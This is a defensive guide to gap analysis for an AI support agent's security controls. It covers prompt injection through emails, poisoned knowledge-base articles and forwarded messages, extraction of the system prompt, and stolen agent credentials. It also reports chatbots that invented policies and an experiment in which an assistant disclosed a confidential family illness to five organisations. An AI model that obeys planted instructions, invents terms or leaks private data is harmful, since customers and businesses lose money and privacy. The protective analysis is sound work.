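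Zeltser and Yu include an asset only if defending it requires something specific to AI. They leave everything else to the Cyber Defense Matrix, Yu's earlier grid for ordinary systems. The shop could enter its refund cap under agent identities, where the Protect cell includes limits on what an agent may do. But the payment service and the order database are ordinary software, so they have no row. A team that fills in only the AI matrix may never check whether an attacker could reach the payment service by another route.

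A mark of "covered" also doesn't show how a control works. In the row for coordination tools, the Protect cell contains both "system-prompt hardening" and plugin allowlisting, which restricts an agent to approved add-ons. A team with a careful system prompt could mark this cell covered without enforcing anything outside the model. Recording the type of control in the cell avoids this.

The second form starts from the controls. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes guidance on cloud and AI security, released version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix in 2026. The matrix contains 247 *control objectives*, statements of what an organisation should achieve, in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). The domains range from data centres and staff to Model Security, which has 13 objectives. For each objective, the Alliance records details including an owner, the stage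 of the system's life at which it applies, and the threats it relates to.

This form is good for finding out who is responsible for what. The Alliance writes separate guidance for model providers, application providers, providers of services that coordinate models, customers and cloud providers. At the shop, the supplier protects the model's parameters, the cloud company guards the building, and the shop restricts the refund credential. Responsibility for filtering harmful replies is less obvious. The supplier may run a filter and assume the shop has its own, while the shop assumes the supplier's is enough. Naming an owner for each objective forces the two to settle who is responsible, but it doesn't show that the owner has done the work. To check that, the Alliance also publishes a questionnaire of 320 questions, which an organisation can answer itself or have a third party assess.

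The third form lists each control beside the threats it is supposed to reduce. RAND, a US research organisation, publishes tables of this kind, with a sentence on why each control is relevant. One table covers AI built into a company's internal products and another covers external products. An analyst can look up a control to see what it is for, or a threat to see which controls might reduce it. This form suits gap analysis most directly because a gap is a risk without adequate controls.

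A control matrix can make a threat look well covered because many controls are listed against it. RAND's table for internal products lists regular monitoring of interactions with the model against 19 threats, including prompt injection. It lists restricting the model's access to networks and internal services against four, and prompt injection is not one of them. Counting entries would therefore favour monitoring, even though monitoring may only reveal an injection afterwards, while restricted access limits what a successful injection can do.

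The table for external products also lists a control against prompt injection, which is to define the model's role and limits, enforce "strict context adherence" and ignore attempts to modify its core instructions. If a developer implements this as a paragraph in the system prompt, similar measures failed to stop most attacks in Aljumaily and colleagues' tests. RAND says the control "ensures" the model stays within its role, but an instruction can't guarantee that. The shop can borrow the table's layout, but it needs to add columns for how each control works and what evidence supports it.

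Developers who want more detail on enforcement may find it in the Agent Control Standard. OWASP (2026) announced in September that it had received the standard as a donation, to extend its guidance towards controls that operate while an agent is running.

### Setting a target with NIST's profiles

An empty cell is a gap only if the organisation needs something in it. The shop trains no models, so it can leave most of the training-data row empty, but an empty Respond cell for its knowledge base deserves attention. An organisation can record which empty cells are gaps by comparing its Current Profile with the Target Profile it has chosen.

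Profile entries have to be specific enough for somebody to tell whether they differ. Suppose the shop's Current Profile records that the payment service rejects any refund above $100, and its Target Profile adds that no customer should receive more than $300 a month in refunds without an employee's approval. The $100 cap doesn't enforce the monthly limit, so comparing the two entries reveals a gap. If the shop had written only "limit refunds" in both profiles, it would not have found the gap.

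An organisation can use a *Community Profile* as a starting point for its target. NIST is drafting one for AI, which it first called the Cyber AI Profile. The preliminary draft of December 2025 has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The shop would mainly need the first. The draft also suggests a priority from 1 to 3 for each outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework, as Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes.

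NIST took comments until the end of January 2026 and held three working sessions in April and May. Collins (2025) reported in *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment* that NIST planned to publish the next version, the initial public draft, during 2026. In the autumn, NIST's page for the project, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as reviewing comments.

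The second NIST project is preparing *overlays* of SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay is a selection of controls from the catalogue, adapted to one kind of system. The project covers five uses of AI, including language-model assistants, single agents and systems of several agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* explains that NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026 because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Older documents keep their original titles, so a search needs to include both the new name and the earlier one, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS).

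By that date NIST had released a concept paper and a discussion draft of one annotated outline. The outline covers predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify, so it does not fit a refund agent. The shop can take ideas from both documents, but for now it has to write most of its target itself.

### A gap between frameworks is not a gap in a system

Organisations that already follow one framework often want to know what another would add. The Alliance answers this for its own matrix by checking each of the 247 objectives against five other frameworks. A *full gap* in its results is an objective that the other framework lacks. Bregkou reports these counts:

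| Framework compared with the Alliance's matrix | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4, German criteria for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI in an organisation | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1 | 18 | 119 | 110 |

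The last column alone is not enough to conclude that a company with ISO 42001 has nearly everything in place or that a company with AIUC-1 has large holes. Of the 104 full gaps for AIUC-1, 97 are deliberate, because AIUC-1 leaves matters such as physical security, staff and office devices to two older schemes, ISO 27001 and SOC 2. A company that also complies with those schemes may have all 97 covered. The other seven are specific to AI and include testing the response to an AI incident and storing models in a safe file format.

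The 110 full gaps for the NIST documents have a similar cause. The AI Risk Management Framework describes how to manage risk, and NIST leaves infrastructure controls such as key management to SP 800-53. An organization that follows the framework could still have excellent key management.

Even if a comparison of ISO 42001 and the Alliance's matrix finds few full gaps, a product may not meet an objective that appears in both. ISO 42001 sets requirements for governing AI, and the Alliance presents its matrix as a way to put them into practice. An organisation can have a policy, a responsible manager and a schedule of reviews while its payment service accepts refunds of any size.

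The Alliance also used its own matrix as the yardstick, so the table shows how fully other frameworks match the matrix but not what they contain that it lacks. OWASP has released a crosswalk, a document linking the entries of several frameworks, which may help with comparisons in other directions, although it too compares documents.

A percentage can mislead in the same way. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* estimates that SP 800-53 provides average coverage of 74.4% across the 243 objectives in an earlier version of the Alliance's matrix. The figure reflects someone's judgement of how closely the text of SP 800-53 matches each objective, not how much AI risk an organisation removes by using it. The average also counts every objective equally, so synchronising computer clocks affects it as much as putting guardrails on a model. Open Security Architecture calls the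 weightings an "informed estimate" and says that qualified assessors should validate them before anyone uses them for compliance.

A company that knows SP 800-53 well can use comparisons like these to see which parts of the Alliance's matrix will be new to it, and to reuse evidence it has already gathered. It still has to examine its own system to find the gaps there.

### Errors in the mappings

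These comparisons also depend on matching the entries correctly, and published mappings contain mistakes. In Open Security Architecture's analysis, several explanations describe a different control from the one in the heading. The gap stated under "Prompt Differentiation", which concerns keeping instructions apart from other text, is about fairness testing and explainability. The one under "Guardrails" is about threat intelligence, and the one under "Data Poisoning Prevention & Detection" is about synthetic data. The mismatches affect many of the AI-specific rows, which an agent's developer would most want to consult. If the estimates for those rows are based on the wrong descriptions, they are of very little use, and the 74.4% average is less reliable as a result.

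OWASP's renumbering of risks between editions is another source of error. In its first LLM list, from 2023, LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure. In the 2025 edition it meant excessive agency, and now it means unbounded consumption. RAND's tables use the 2023 numbers, so someone who looks there for controls for the current LLM06 will find measures against data leaks instead of spending limits.

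Zeltser and Yu's guide to where each OWASP risk belongs in their matrix mixes two editions of the OWASP list, at least in the May 2026 copy. It labels LLM02 "Insecure Output Handling", a name from 2023, but otherwise follows the 2025 numbering. In the 2025 edition, LLM02 is sensitive information disclosure, as OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* shows, and it has kept that meaning in 2026. As a result, the guide lists output handling under two numbers and omits sensitive information disclosure. This omission is important because disclosure rose from sixth place to second in the 2025 edition, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* reported.

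The mistake is only in the guide. The matrix includes tools against data leaks in its row for runtime data, so a team that works through every cell should still find the risk. A team that relied on the guide to check its coverage of OWASP's list could miss it. Zeltser and Yu revise their work, and Zeltser already uses newer names for two of the rows in *Making Sense of Security for AI*, so the label may have changed too. The shop can protect itself by writing the year beside every number, as in "LLM06:2026", and noting the version of each catalogue. OWASP now similarly keeps its mappings to nine other frameworks in one appendix, with the version of each fixed.

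Mapping 247 objectives by hand is slow. A language model can produce a complete, well-formatted mapping in minutes, but it adds a newer kind of error, and there is no official mapping to check the result against. *NIST Releases Draft Guide for AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Framework Analysis* (Vance, 2026) reports that NIST is exploring related uses. Its draft guide, published in August 2026, includes prompts for reviewing policies, describing an organisation's current state and planning its target state.

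In *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, an article for the Alliance, Voicu (2026) proposes five tests that work without such a key. She tried them on a model that sorted 20 of the Alliance's controls by their role in managing risk: acting directly on harmful events, keeping other controls working, or supporting decisions.

The first test compares the model with a human expert. Simple accuracy is a poor measure here, because one category may contain most of the controls. If 60% of them belong to one category, a program that always gives that answer is right 60% of the time. Voicu therefore uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

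κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which the two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. The program that always gives the same answer scores zero. An accuracy of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.4 if chance alone would produce 75% agreement.

The model reached a kappa of 0.847 with the expert, which is high. Voicu also reports 0.924 for a group of four raters, but three of the four were runs of the same model, so that figure largely measures how consistent the model is between runs. The model passed the second test, violating none of the 82 rules about which categories may go together.

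The model did worse on the other tests. Published mappings gave an independent answer for 11 of the controls, and the model's answer matched 7 of them. Rewording a control while keeping its meaning changed the model's answer about one time in five. Voicu also wrote eight pairs of descriptions that used nearly the same words but described different roles, such as assessing a threat in one and resisting it in the other. The model distinguished the roles in only three pairs.

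Eight pairs are too few for a precise failure rate, and Voicu chose them to be difficult. The disagreement with published mappings may not be the model's fault, since those mappings also rest on judgement. But confusing assessment with resistance is an especially serious mistake in a gap analysis. "Test whether planted instructions can trigger refunds" and "prevent planted instructions from triggering refunds" share most of their words. If a model classifies both as protection, the matrix will list a safeguard that does not exist, and the high overall agreement with the expert will not reveal the error.

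Voicu advises having an analyst independently classify a sample of perhaps 20 to 30 controls that covers every category. A large organisation should do at least this before relying on a model's mapping. It should also review every entry the model has labelled as protection, because an error there would hide a gap. The shop can classify its six controls by hand in an afternoon.

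## Filling in the matrix and reading the gaps

To tell what a control covers, an analyst needs to know what passes through the point where it sits, so the shop maps its agent before filling in the matrix.

### Mapping the support agent

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) borrows source-sink analysis from older software security. A *source* is a way to influence the system, such as an email that the model reads. A *sink* is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both, so the analyst lists the sources and sinks and works out which sources can lead to which sinks.

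Outsiders' text reaches the shop's model in more ways than the list of six controls suggests. The obvious one is the customer's email, including anything the customer forwards or quotes. Another is the knowledge base, which contains product pages imported from manufacturers as well as policy articles written by employees. The order record is easier to miss. It comes from a database that the shop trusts, but it includes a delivery note that the customer typed at checkout.

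For each source, the shop should write down who can change it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) separates attackers who control content that an application may later retrieve, such as web pages or support tickets, from insiders with privileged access to prompts, stored data or model versions. Teaching slides from UT Austin use OpenAI's framing but add accidents, such as a stale file. At the shop, an outdated returns article could mislead the model just as a planted one could.

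Harm can leave the system through the refund request and the reply. The reply needs a closer look because it can contain personal data, a false promise or an unsafe link, and because it matters who receives it. While tracing the reply, the shop discovers that the model can fill in a copy field. A developer had added the field so that customers could also have a reply sent to a partner, but nobody had mentioned it when describing the agent.

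The map also has to include credentials, because anyone who holds the agent's payment credential can request refunds without going through the model. Ordinary inventories tend to leave this out. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) scored the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, and two variants for AI on 16 features that matter for agents. None covered more than the equivalent of two, and they lacked proper fields for tool permissions, approval steps, the scope of credentials and external actions. The paper's own format scores 14, which is unsurprising because the same researchers chose the features, but the missing fields make a good checklist for a map.

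### Turning threats into events

Each row of the matrix should describe an event with a source, an action and a consequence. For example, a customer forwards a fake delivery notice that contains a hidden instruction, the agent copies its reply to an outside address, and a stranger receives the customer's name, address and order. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026), which reviewed software projects for AI agents, similarly recommends that developers name the trigger, the asset at stake, the required control and a repeatable test of whether the control stops the attack.

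A row that names only a threat can look full when much of it is empty. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) matches 15 threats to controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. Its examples for prompt injection are input validation, least privilege and access enforcement. The paper leaves the choice of specific controls to a risk assessment, so it does not present this row as a finished analysis. But if the shop treated it as one, it could truthfully fill in all three controls and conclude that it had dealt with prompt injection, because the email classifier validates input, the refund cap limits what the agent can do with its access, and the order database enforces access.

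Five of the eight events in the shop's table below involve text that misleads the model. The classifier acts on four of them, and the cap and the database each act on one. None of the three affects the fifth, a poisoned knowledge-base article. The single row for prompt injection would have hidden this gap.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study* found the same problem in real projects, which sometimes had general controls but lacked the one for the dangerous action. In hexstrike-ai, for example, the browser agent could visit any web address and return secrets it found there, and the researchers found no control that limited which sites it could visit. They searched for controls with a fixed rule, so they may have missed some.

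Published frameworks show a similar pattern. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to agents. The best, from OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, covered 65.3% of the threats, counting moderate or indirect guidance, but gave a direct and specific countermeasure for only 14.5%.

Splitting rows adds work, since 193 rows and six controls would give the shop 1,158 cells to fill in. A workable rule is to split a row only when two events in it would receive different marks in at least one column. Refunds of $400 and $4,000 can share a row because every control handles them the same way, but five refunds of $80 need a separate row because the cap stops a single $400 refund and doesn't stop the five smaller ones.

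### How to mark a cell

Each cell records how the control acts on that event: instruction, detection, enforcement or none. A control that can only reveal the event after the harm is marked "late detection", to distinguish it from a filter that holds back a message before it goes out.

Each cell also records the evidence. "Tested" means somebody tried the event, or a close imitation, on the running system and recorded the result. "Documented" means the code, settings or supplier's documentation show that the control covers this path, but nobody has tried it. "Assumed" means somebody believes the control covers this path but has neither kind of evidence. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), on coding agents that can do more than their task allows, draws a similar distinction. Its matrix has one column for restricting what an agent can do and another for retesting to verify that the restriction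 blocks the action.

The evidence mark records how a control was checked, not how strong it is. An instruction that held up against a dozen emails counts as tested, but it is weaker protection than an untested limit that a programmer has read in the payment service's settings. The analyst should also write the date and model version beside every test.

The analyst marks each control against the consequence named in the row. If a control affects another part of the event but doesn't prevent or limit that consequence, the analyst enters "none". When two marks seem defensible, the analyst should choose the weaker one, because a missed gap may hurt the shop much more than spending an hour on an unnecessary check.

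In this invented example, the shop has the following evidence. Its developers sent the agent a dozen emails asking for large refunds, and it refused them all. A programmer used the agent's access to request another customer's order, and the database denied the request. The payment service's settings show the $100 cap, but nobody has tried to exceed it. The supplier's documentation describes which emails the classifier scans and what it looks for. The written procedure for the weekly log review tells the employee to look for refunds that the payment service rejected, and lists nothing else. Besides its two prohibitions, the system prompt tells the model to take returns terms from the knowledge base.

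| Risk | System prompt | Email classifier | Output filter | Order database | Refund cap | Weekly log review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An email talks the agent into a refund above $100 | Instruction, tested | Detection, documented | None | None | Enforcement, documented | Late detection, assumed |
| 2. A customer collects many refunds of $100 or less with false claims | None | None | None | None | None | Late detection, assumed |
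| 3. An email gets the agent to send out another customer's order | Instruction, assumed | Detection, documented | Detection, assumed | Enforcement, tested | None | Late detection, assumed |
| 4. A forwarded message makes the agent copy a customer's data to an outside address | None | Detection, documented | Detection, assumed | None | None | Late detection, assumed |
| 5. A poisoned knowledge-base article makes the agent send customers to a fake refund page | None | None | None | None | None | Late detection, assumed |
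| 6. An email gets the agent to reveal its system prompt | None | Detection, documented | None | None | None | Late detection, assumed |
| 7. A thief uses the agent's stolen credential to request thousands of refunds of $100 or less directly from the payment service | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| 8. The supplier changes the model version, and the new model invents returns terms | Instruction, assumed | None | None | None | None | Late detection, assumed |

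These eight rows are a selection. A full table would include others, such as one for an attacker who sends long emails to run up the shop's bill for the model.

### Cells that are easy to get wrong

The classifier shouldn't get a mark for the poisoned article, even though the article contains the kind of planted instruction it is meant to detect. The classifier reads incoming emails, and the article reaches the model later, through the knowledge-base search. Commercial products can have the same gap. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, part of the documentation for a filtering service from Amazon's cloud business, explains that developers can put tags around the parts of a prompt they want checked. The service doesn't process anything outside the tags, and AWS mentions knowledge bases as content that a developer may consider safe and leave out. An article may therefore go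 unscanned because of a deliberate setting, and no error message will appear.

The other cells in that row are empty for simpler reasons. The system prompt has no rule about links, and a link to a fake refund page isn't personal data, so the output filter has nothing to flag. If the article told the agent to refund $400 instead, the cap would stop the refund. So knowing that the attack comes from a poisoned article isn't enough to fill in the row.

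The refund cap gets "none" for many small refunds because the harm in that row is the total. If a customer collects 300 refunds of $90, the shop loses $27,000, and the payment service accepts every request. In its essay, OpenAI uses the example of a support agent that issues refunds. Because OpenAI expects people to mislead the agent, it describes deterministic systems that limit how much a customer can receive in refunds. That per-customer limit and the shop's per-refund cap could easily both appear as "refund limit" in a list of controls.

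The classifier has no effect on small refunds either, because an email falsely claiming that a lamp arrived broken contains no injected instruction. OpenAI reports that input classifiers don't usually catch well-developed attacks, and compares detecting them to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Its example is a 2025 email that reads like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and asks the reader's assistant to submit an employee's details to an outside system. The attack worked in 50% of tests on ChatGPT. The shop should therefore read "detection, documented" in the other rows as protection against fairly crude attacks.

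The order database gets different marks for the two leaks of customer data. The database matters a great deal when a customer asks for someone else's order. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Zenity showed how a customer-service agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio could leak a company's entire customer database. Tenable, another security company, used a simple injection to make a Copilot Studio agent disclose several customers' records, including credit-card information. The shop's database prevents such leaks of orders unless an attacker can write under another customer's identity. The database would then accept the request, and the programmer's test did not cover that case.

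With the forwarded delivery notice, the attacker wants the records of the customer who is writing. The software correctly identifies the customer and the database correctly releases the order, but the reply also goes to an extra address. The system prompt forbids disclosing *other* customers' data, so that rule doesn't apply. The output filter might help, but it has to let through the customer's own name and address because most replies properly contain them. It would catch this leak only if it compared the data with every recipient. Nobody at the shop knows whether it does, so the cell is "assumed".

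The weekly log review covers only the rows in which an attack passes through the agent, because the logs record only what the agent receives, requests and sends. A thief who calls the payment service directly leaves no trace in the logs and avoids every control that acts on emails, replies or the model. The cap still applies, but a script could collect $500,000 by requesting $100 five thousand times.

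Criminals have used an agent's access in this way. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that in August 2025 an attacker it tracks as UNC6395 exported large volumes of data from companies' accounts at Salesforce, a provider of customer databases. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. The attacker used stolen access tokens belonging to Drift, which CyberScoop describes as an AI chat agent for sales. These gave access to Salesforce, so the attacker did not need to mislead the model.

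For refunds above $100, the log review is also weaker than it appears. Under the procedure, the employee looks for rejected refunds, which are the ones the cap stopped. If the cap failed, the refund would go through and would not be among them. The employee might still notice it, so the mark is "late detection, assumed".

### Reading the rows

The row for the stolen credential is empty. The shop had considered what customers might write to its agent, but not that someone could attack without writing to it.

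An instruction is the only control that acts before invented returns terms cause harm. It may work better here than in the tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, since nobody is trying to defeat it. But the shop has no second protection if the new model follows the instruction less reliably than the old one did.

Late detection is the only control against small refunds and the poisoned article. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether the shop can reverse the harm. It can close the account of a customer who has collected false refunds and may recover some of the money. The article is the more worrying gap, even though the two rows have identical marks, because the shop can't retrieve card details that customers have typed into a fake refund page, and up to a week may pass before an employee reads the log.

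The system prompt's row has nearly as few controls, with only one detector and the log, but that matters less because the shop's prompt contains no credentials. A leak could still be a step in a longer attack, which a table with one event per row shows badly. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) models such attacks with attack–defence trees, which diagram the steps to an attacker's goal and the defences against each step. The shop could draw one for the two or three rows where it has most to lose.

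The best-protected rows are the large refund and the leak of another customer's order, the two harms the shop's developers had in mind from the start. There is a similar imbalance in research, where *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) found that many proposed defences focus on what an agent perceives and how it reasons, while enforcement of limits on actions and resource use is less mature.

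### Reading the columns

The analyst can read the table in the other direction by crossing out one control at a time and looking at what remains.

| Control crossed out | Effect on the table |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Invented returns terms (8) has only late detection |
| Email classifier | Disclosure of the prompt (6) has only late detection; the outside address (4) depends on an output filter that nobody has checked |
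| Output filter | No risk loses its last protection |
| Order database | Another customer's order (3) loses its only enforcement |
| Refund cap | The large refund (1) loses its only enforcement |
| Weekly log review | Small refunds (2) and the poisoned article (5) have nothing |

For each control, the analyst should ask which rows would lose their last enforcement without it, as well as which would become empty. Without the refund cap, the large refund would still have three marks in its row, for an instruction, a detector and a review after the event, but none of these limits what someone can obtain with a persuasive email. If the analyst checked only for empty rows, the cap would seem dispensable and the log review would look like the shop's most important control.

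From the table, the output filter looks like the control the shop would miss least, but that doesn't justify removing it. Both of its marks are "assumed", so the shop doesn't know what it does for those two risks. It may also be the main protection against a risk that isn't in the table, such as exposing an employee's private phone number from an internal article.

A column can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. The software company MuleSoft offers a connection to Amazon's filtering service that, by default, rejects a request when the service fails or takes too long to answer. A customer can choose "fail open" instead, which lets traffic through unchecked. If the shop's classifier were set to fail open, an outage would remove its marks from four rows at once. The shop should note the setting at the top of the column.

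A change of model version also affects cells outside its own row. The system prompt's "tested" mark against large refunds is based on a dozen emails sent to the old model. When the supplier replaces that model, the mark should fall to "assumed" until someone repeats the test. Repeating it matters because Barbieri and colleagues saw written rules help one model and hurt another. The classifier can change too. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the company updates the models behind its filters automatically and recommends that customers keep testing. The cap and the database restriction don't use a model, so their marks don't change.

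### Common errors

An easy mistake is to tick a cell just because the company has bought a product for it. AWS warns that, for two of the ways a developer can send a prompt through its service, the service filters prompt attacks only if the developer tags the user's input. Without the tags, a company could pay for the filter, see it in its settings and tick the cell, but have no protection against prompt attacks sent in these ways.

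Coverage can also shrink when developers rearrange an application. *Guardrails and human review*, OpenAI's guide for developers, explains that in its toolkit an input check runs only for the first agent in a chain, and an output check only for the agent that produces the final answer. Suppose the shop splits its agent in two, one to read emails and one to issue refunds. The input check would still examine the customer's email, but not what the first agent passes to the second. OpenAI advises putting a check next to the tool that causes the effect, which here is the tool that issues refunds.

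The guide also distinguishes checks that finish before the main agent starts from checks that run alongside it, which is faster. An agent may begin work before a parallel check returns its result, so an analyst should find out which kind is in use before writing "detection" instead of "late detection".

Analysts also count one mechanism twice. Someone working from several catalogues may list "access control", "least privilege" and "order database restriction" against the leak of another customer's order, when all three refer to one rule in one database. The overlap is harder to spot when different checks run on a single service. An AWS guardrail, for example, can combine several filters and apply them to both prompts and replies. If the shop's classifier and output filter both ran on such a service, they would detect different things, but one outage could disable both.

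To find duplicates, the analyst can ask which faults would disable each control. If a single fault would disable two controls, the analyst should link their entries in the table so that nobody treats them as independent layers. The $100 limit in the system prompt and the $100 limit in the payment service count as separate layers, because misleading the model disables only the first.

Security teams also tend to leave out failures that need no attacker. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes two involving customer-service chatbots. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-fare ticket, although the airline had no such policy. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. In 2025 the support bot of Cursor, a coding company, told a developer that each subscription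 was limited to one device. The bot had made up the rule, which spread on Hacker News and Reddit before the company's correction reached users. An analyst who lists only attacks would have no row for either event. The shop's row for invented returns terms covers both, provided the analyst also considers that the current model might invent terms even if its version hasn't changed.

An AI assistant can also send private information to outsiders without an attacker or any planted text. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* describes an experiment by Vals AI in which six assistants tried to get a refund for a cancelled train ticket after the claims deadline. One of them, running on Claude Fable 5.1, found a confidential email about the illness of the passenger's mother and told five organisations about it, including the bank and two ombudsmen. Vals AI ran each model only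 once and told the assistants to try everything possible, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

That affects the shop's row for data copied to an outside address, where the classifier is marked "detection, documented". If the model adds the wrong recipient by mistake, the email contains nothing for the classifier to detect, so the correct mark is "none". Under the rule for splitting rows, the shop needs a ninth row for the accidental version, where the only controls are an unchecked output filter and the log review.

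### A published matrix that separates error from attack

Goujon (2026), an architect at IBM, deals with this difference inside the cell. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* sets nine threats to systems of cooperating agents against six countermeasures. The threats include hidden instructions in a tool's description, prompt injection through retrieved documents, and an agent's gradual drift from its instructions. The countermeasures include isolating untrusted input, allowing only approved tools, authorising every action outside the model, and auditing the *reasoning trace*, an agent's record of how it reached a decision.

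Some of the audit cells have two ratings. Goujon considers the trace strong evidence when an agent makes a mistake or drifts unintentionally, because it shows what went wrong. He rates it as no protection against an adversary who controls the component that writes the trace, since the adversary can make it show anything. He shades these cells by the lower rating so that a quick look at the matrix doesn't give too favourable an impression.

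The same analysis applies to the shop's log review. If the log contains the model's explanation for each refund, an employee can use it to spot a model that misunderstands the returns policy. But if a customer persuades the model that an intact lamp arrived broken, the model will log the customer's story as its explanation, and the entry will look normal. Amounts and recipients recorded by the payment service and the mail server are better evidence, because the model doesn't write them.

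Goujon also qualifies the "strong" rating for authorising actions outside the model. The rating refers to the limit on how far an agent can go and doesn't rule out abuse within that limit. The shop's refund cap has the same weakness.

Two of the threats have no strong countermeasure among the six. One is an insider who holds a valid signing key and approves a malicious policy, which the enforcement software can't distinguish from a legitimate one. The other is a compromise of the company that provides the model. An altered model can propose actions that all look permissible. Goujon names measures outside the six for both threats, such as requiring two people to approve a policy and verifying which model is running. He keeps the two rows in the matrix because, he argues, a gap can't be addressed if it is left unstated.

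The shop's table has no row for an insider. An employee with access to the payment service's settings could raise the cap to $10,000, and an accomplice could then ask the agent for a large refund. The cell marked "enforcement, documented" would no longer be accurate. The row for a change of model version applies only if the supplier is honest, so a tampered model would also need its own row.

The ratings in Goujon's matrix are his own expert judgement. The book is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it reports no experiments. Goujon labels his main claims by status, from guaranteed by construction to empirically measured, but labels none of his figures "measured". Another expert might well rate some cells differently. His reasons for the double ratings and the two weak rows are easier to check than the ratings themselves, and they hold for the shop. He also proposes using the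 matrix to set the minimum scope of a quarterly attack exercise and to define which risks managers formally accept, so any threat missing from the matrix would be missing from both.

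## Calculating what the layers stop together

The shop's matrix marks both the email classifier and the output filter as acting on a forwarded message that makes the agent copy a customer's data to an outside address. The filter adds protection only to the extent that it catches attacks the classifier misses, and the matrix doesn't record how often it does.

### The multiplication argument

People usually argue for adding layers by multiplying their miss rates. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of these messages and the output filter misses 20% (both figures are invented). If the filter still misses 20% of the messages that get past the classifier, the joint miss rate is 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%. A third layer that misses 20% of what remains would reduce it to 0.4%.

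Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, calculate this for an insurance company's assistant. They assume that the model refuses 60% of direct injections, an input classifier stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6% get through. The result depends on the attack. When an instruction is planted in a document that the assistant retrieves, adding the input classifier lowers the attack's success rate only from 80% to 76%, because the classifier reads the user's question but not the document. None of the three layers stops a user from retrieving a document they have no right to see.

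These rates are assumptions, but they show why an analyst should multiply them only within one row of the matrix. A supplier's overall detection rate for injections doesn't apply to the shop's poisoned knowledge-base article, because the classifier never reads the article and so always misses it.

Even within a row, multiplying is correct only if the layers fail independently, meaning that one layer missing a message doesn't change the other's chance of missing it. Differences in difficulty are enough to break this condition. For example, if 900 of 1,000 attack emails are crude and 100 are subtle, two detectors that each miss 5% of the crude emails and 55% of the subtle ones will each miss 45 + 55 = 100 emails, or 10% overall. If the detectors fail independently among emails of the same kind, both will miss about 2 crude emails (0.05 × 0.05 × 900) and about 30 subtle ones (0.55 × 0.55 × 100).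 The joint miss rate is a little over 3%, about three times the 1% that multiplying the overall rates would give. The difference arises only because both detectors miss subtle emails more often, so it can occur even if they come from different companies and share no code.

### An exact formula for two layers

A short formula corrects the product for any tendency to fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, state it for two safeguards that receive the same input:

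*P* = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *P* is the joint miss rate, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two layers' separate miss rates, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is zero if the misses are independent, positive if the layers tend to miss the same cases, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. For each harmful case, a layer scores 1 if it misses the case and 0 if it catches it. The average of these scores is the layer's miss rate *p*, and their standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The product of two layers' scores for a case is 1 only if both layers missed it, so the average of these products is *P*. The correlation is *P* − *p*₁*p*₂ divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and rearranging this gives the formula. The formula is therefore exact for any two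 layers on any set of cases, whatever makes them fail.

For the shop's invented miss rates of 10% and 20%, the square root is 0.12. With no correlation the joint miss rate is 2%, and with a correlation of 0.3 it is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 5.6%. The joint rate can't exceed 10%, because any message that both layers miss is one the classifier misses. It reaches 10% at a correlation of 0.67. The correlation can reach 1 only when both layers have the same miss rate, so correlations for different pairs of layers are not directly comparable.

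If one layer never misses, *P* is zero whatever the other layer does. The refund cap is meant to be such a layer. If one layer always misses, it adds nothing, and *P* equals the other layer's miss rate.

The formula shows how far the product of the layers' separate miss rates can be from their joint miss rate. A modest correlation is enough to make the product wrong by a factor of two or three. The formula doesn't help the shop find its own joint miss rate, because measuring ρ requires running both layers on the same cases, and at that point the shop can count the cases that both missed.

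### Two judges, and a judge with rules

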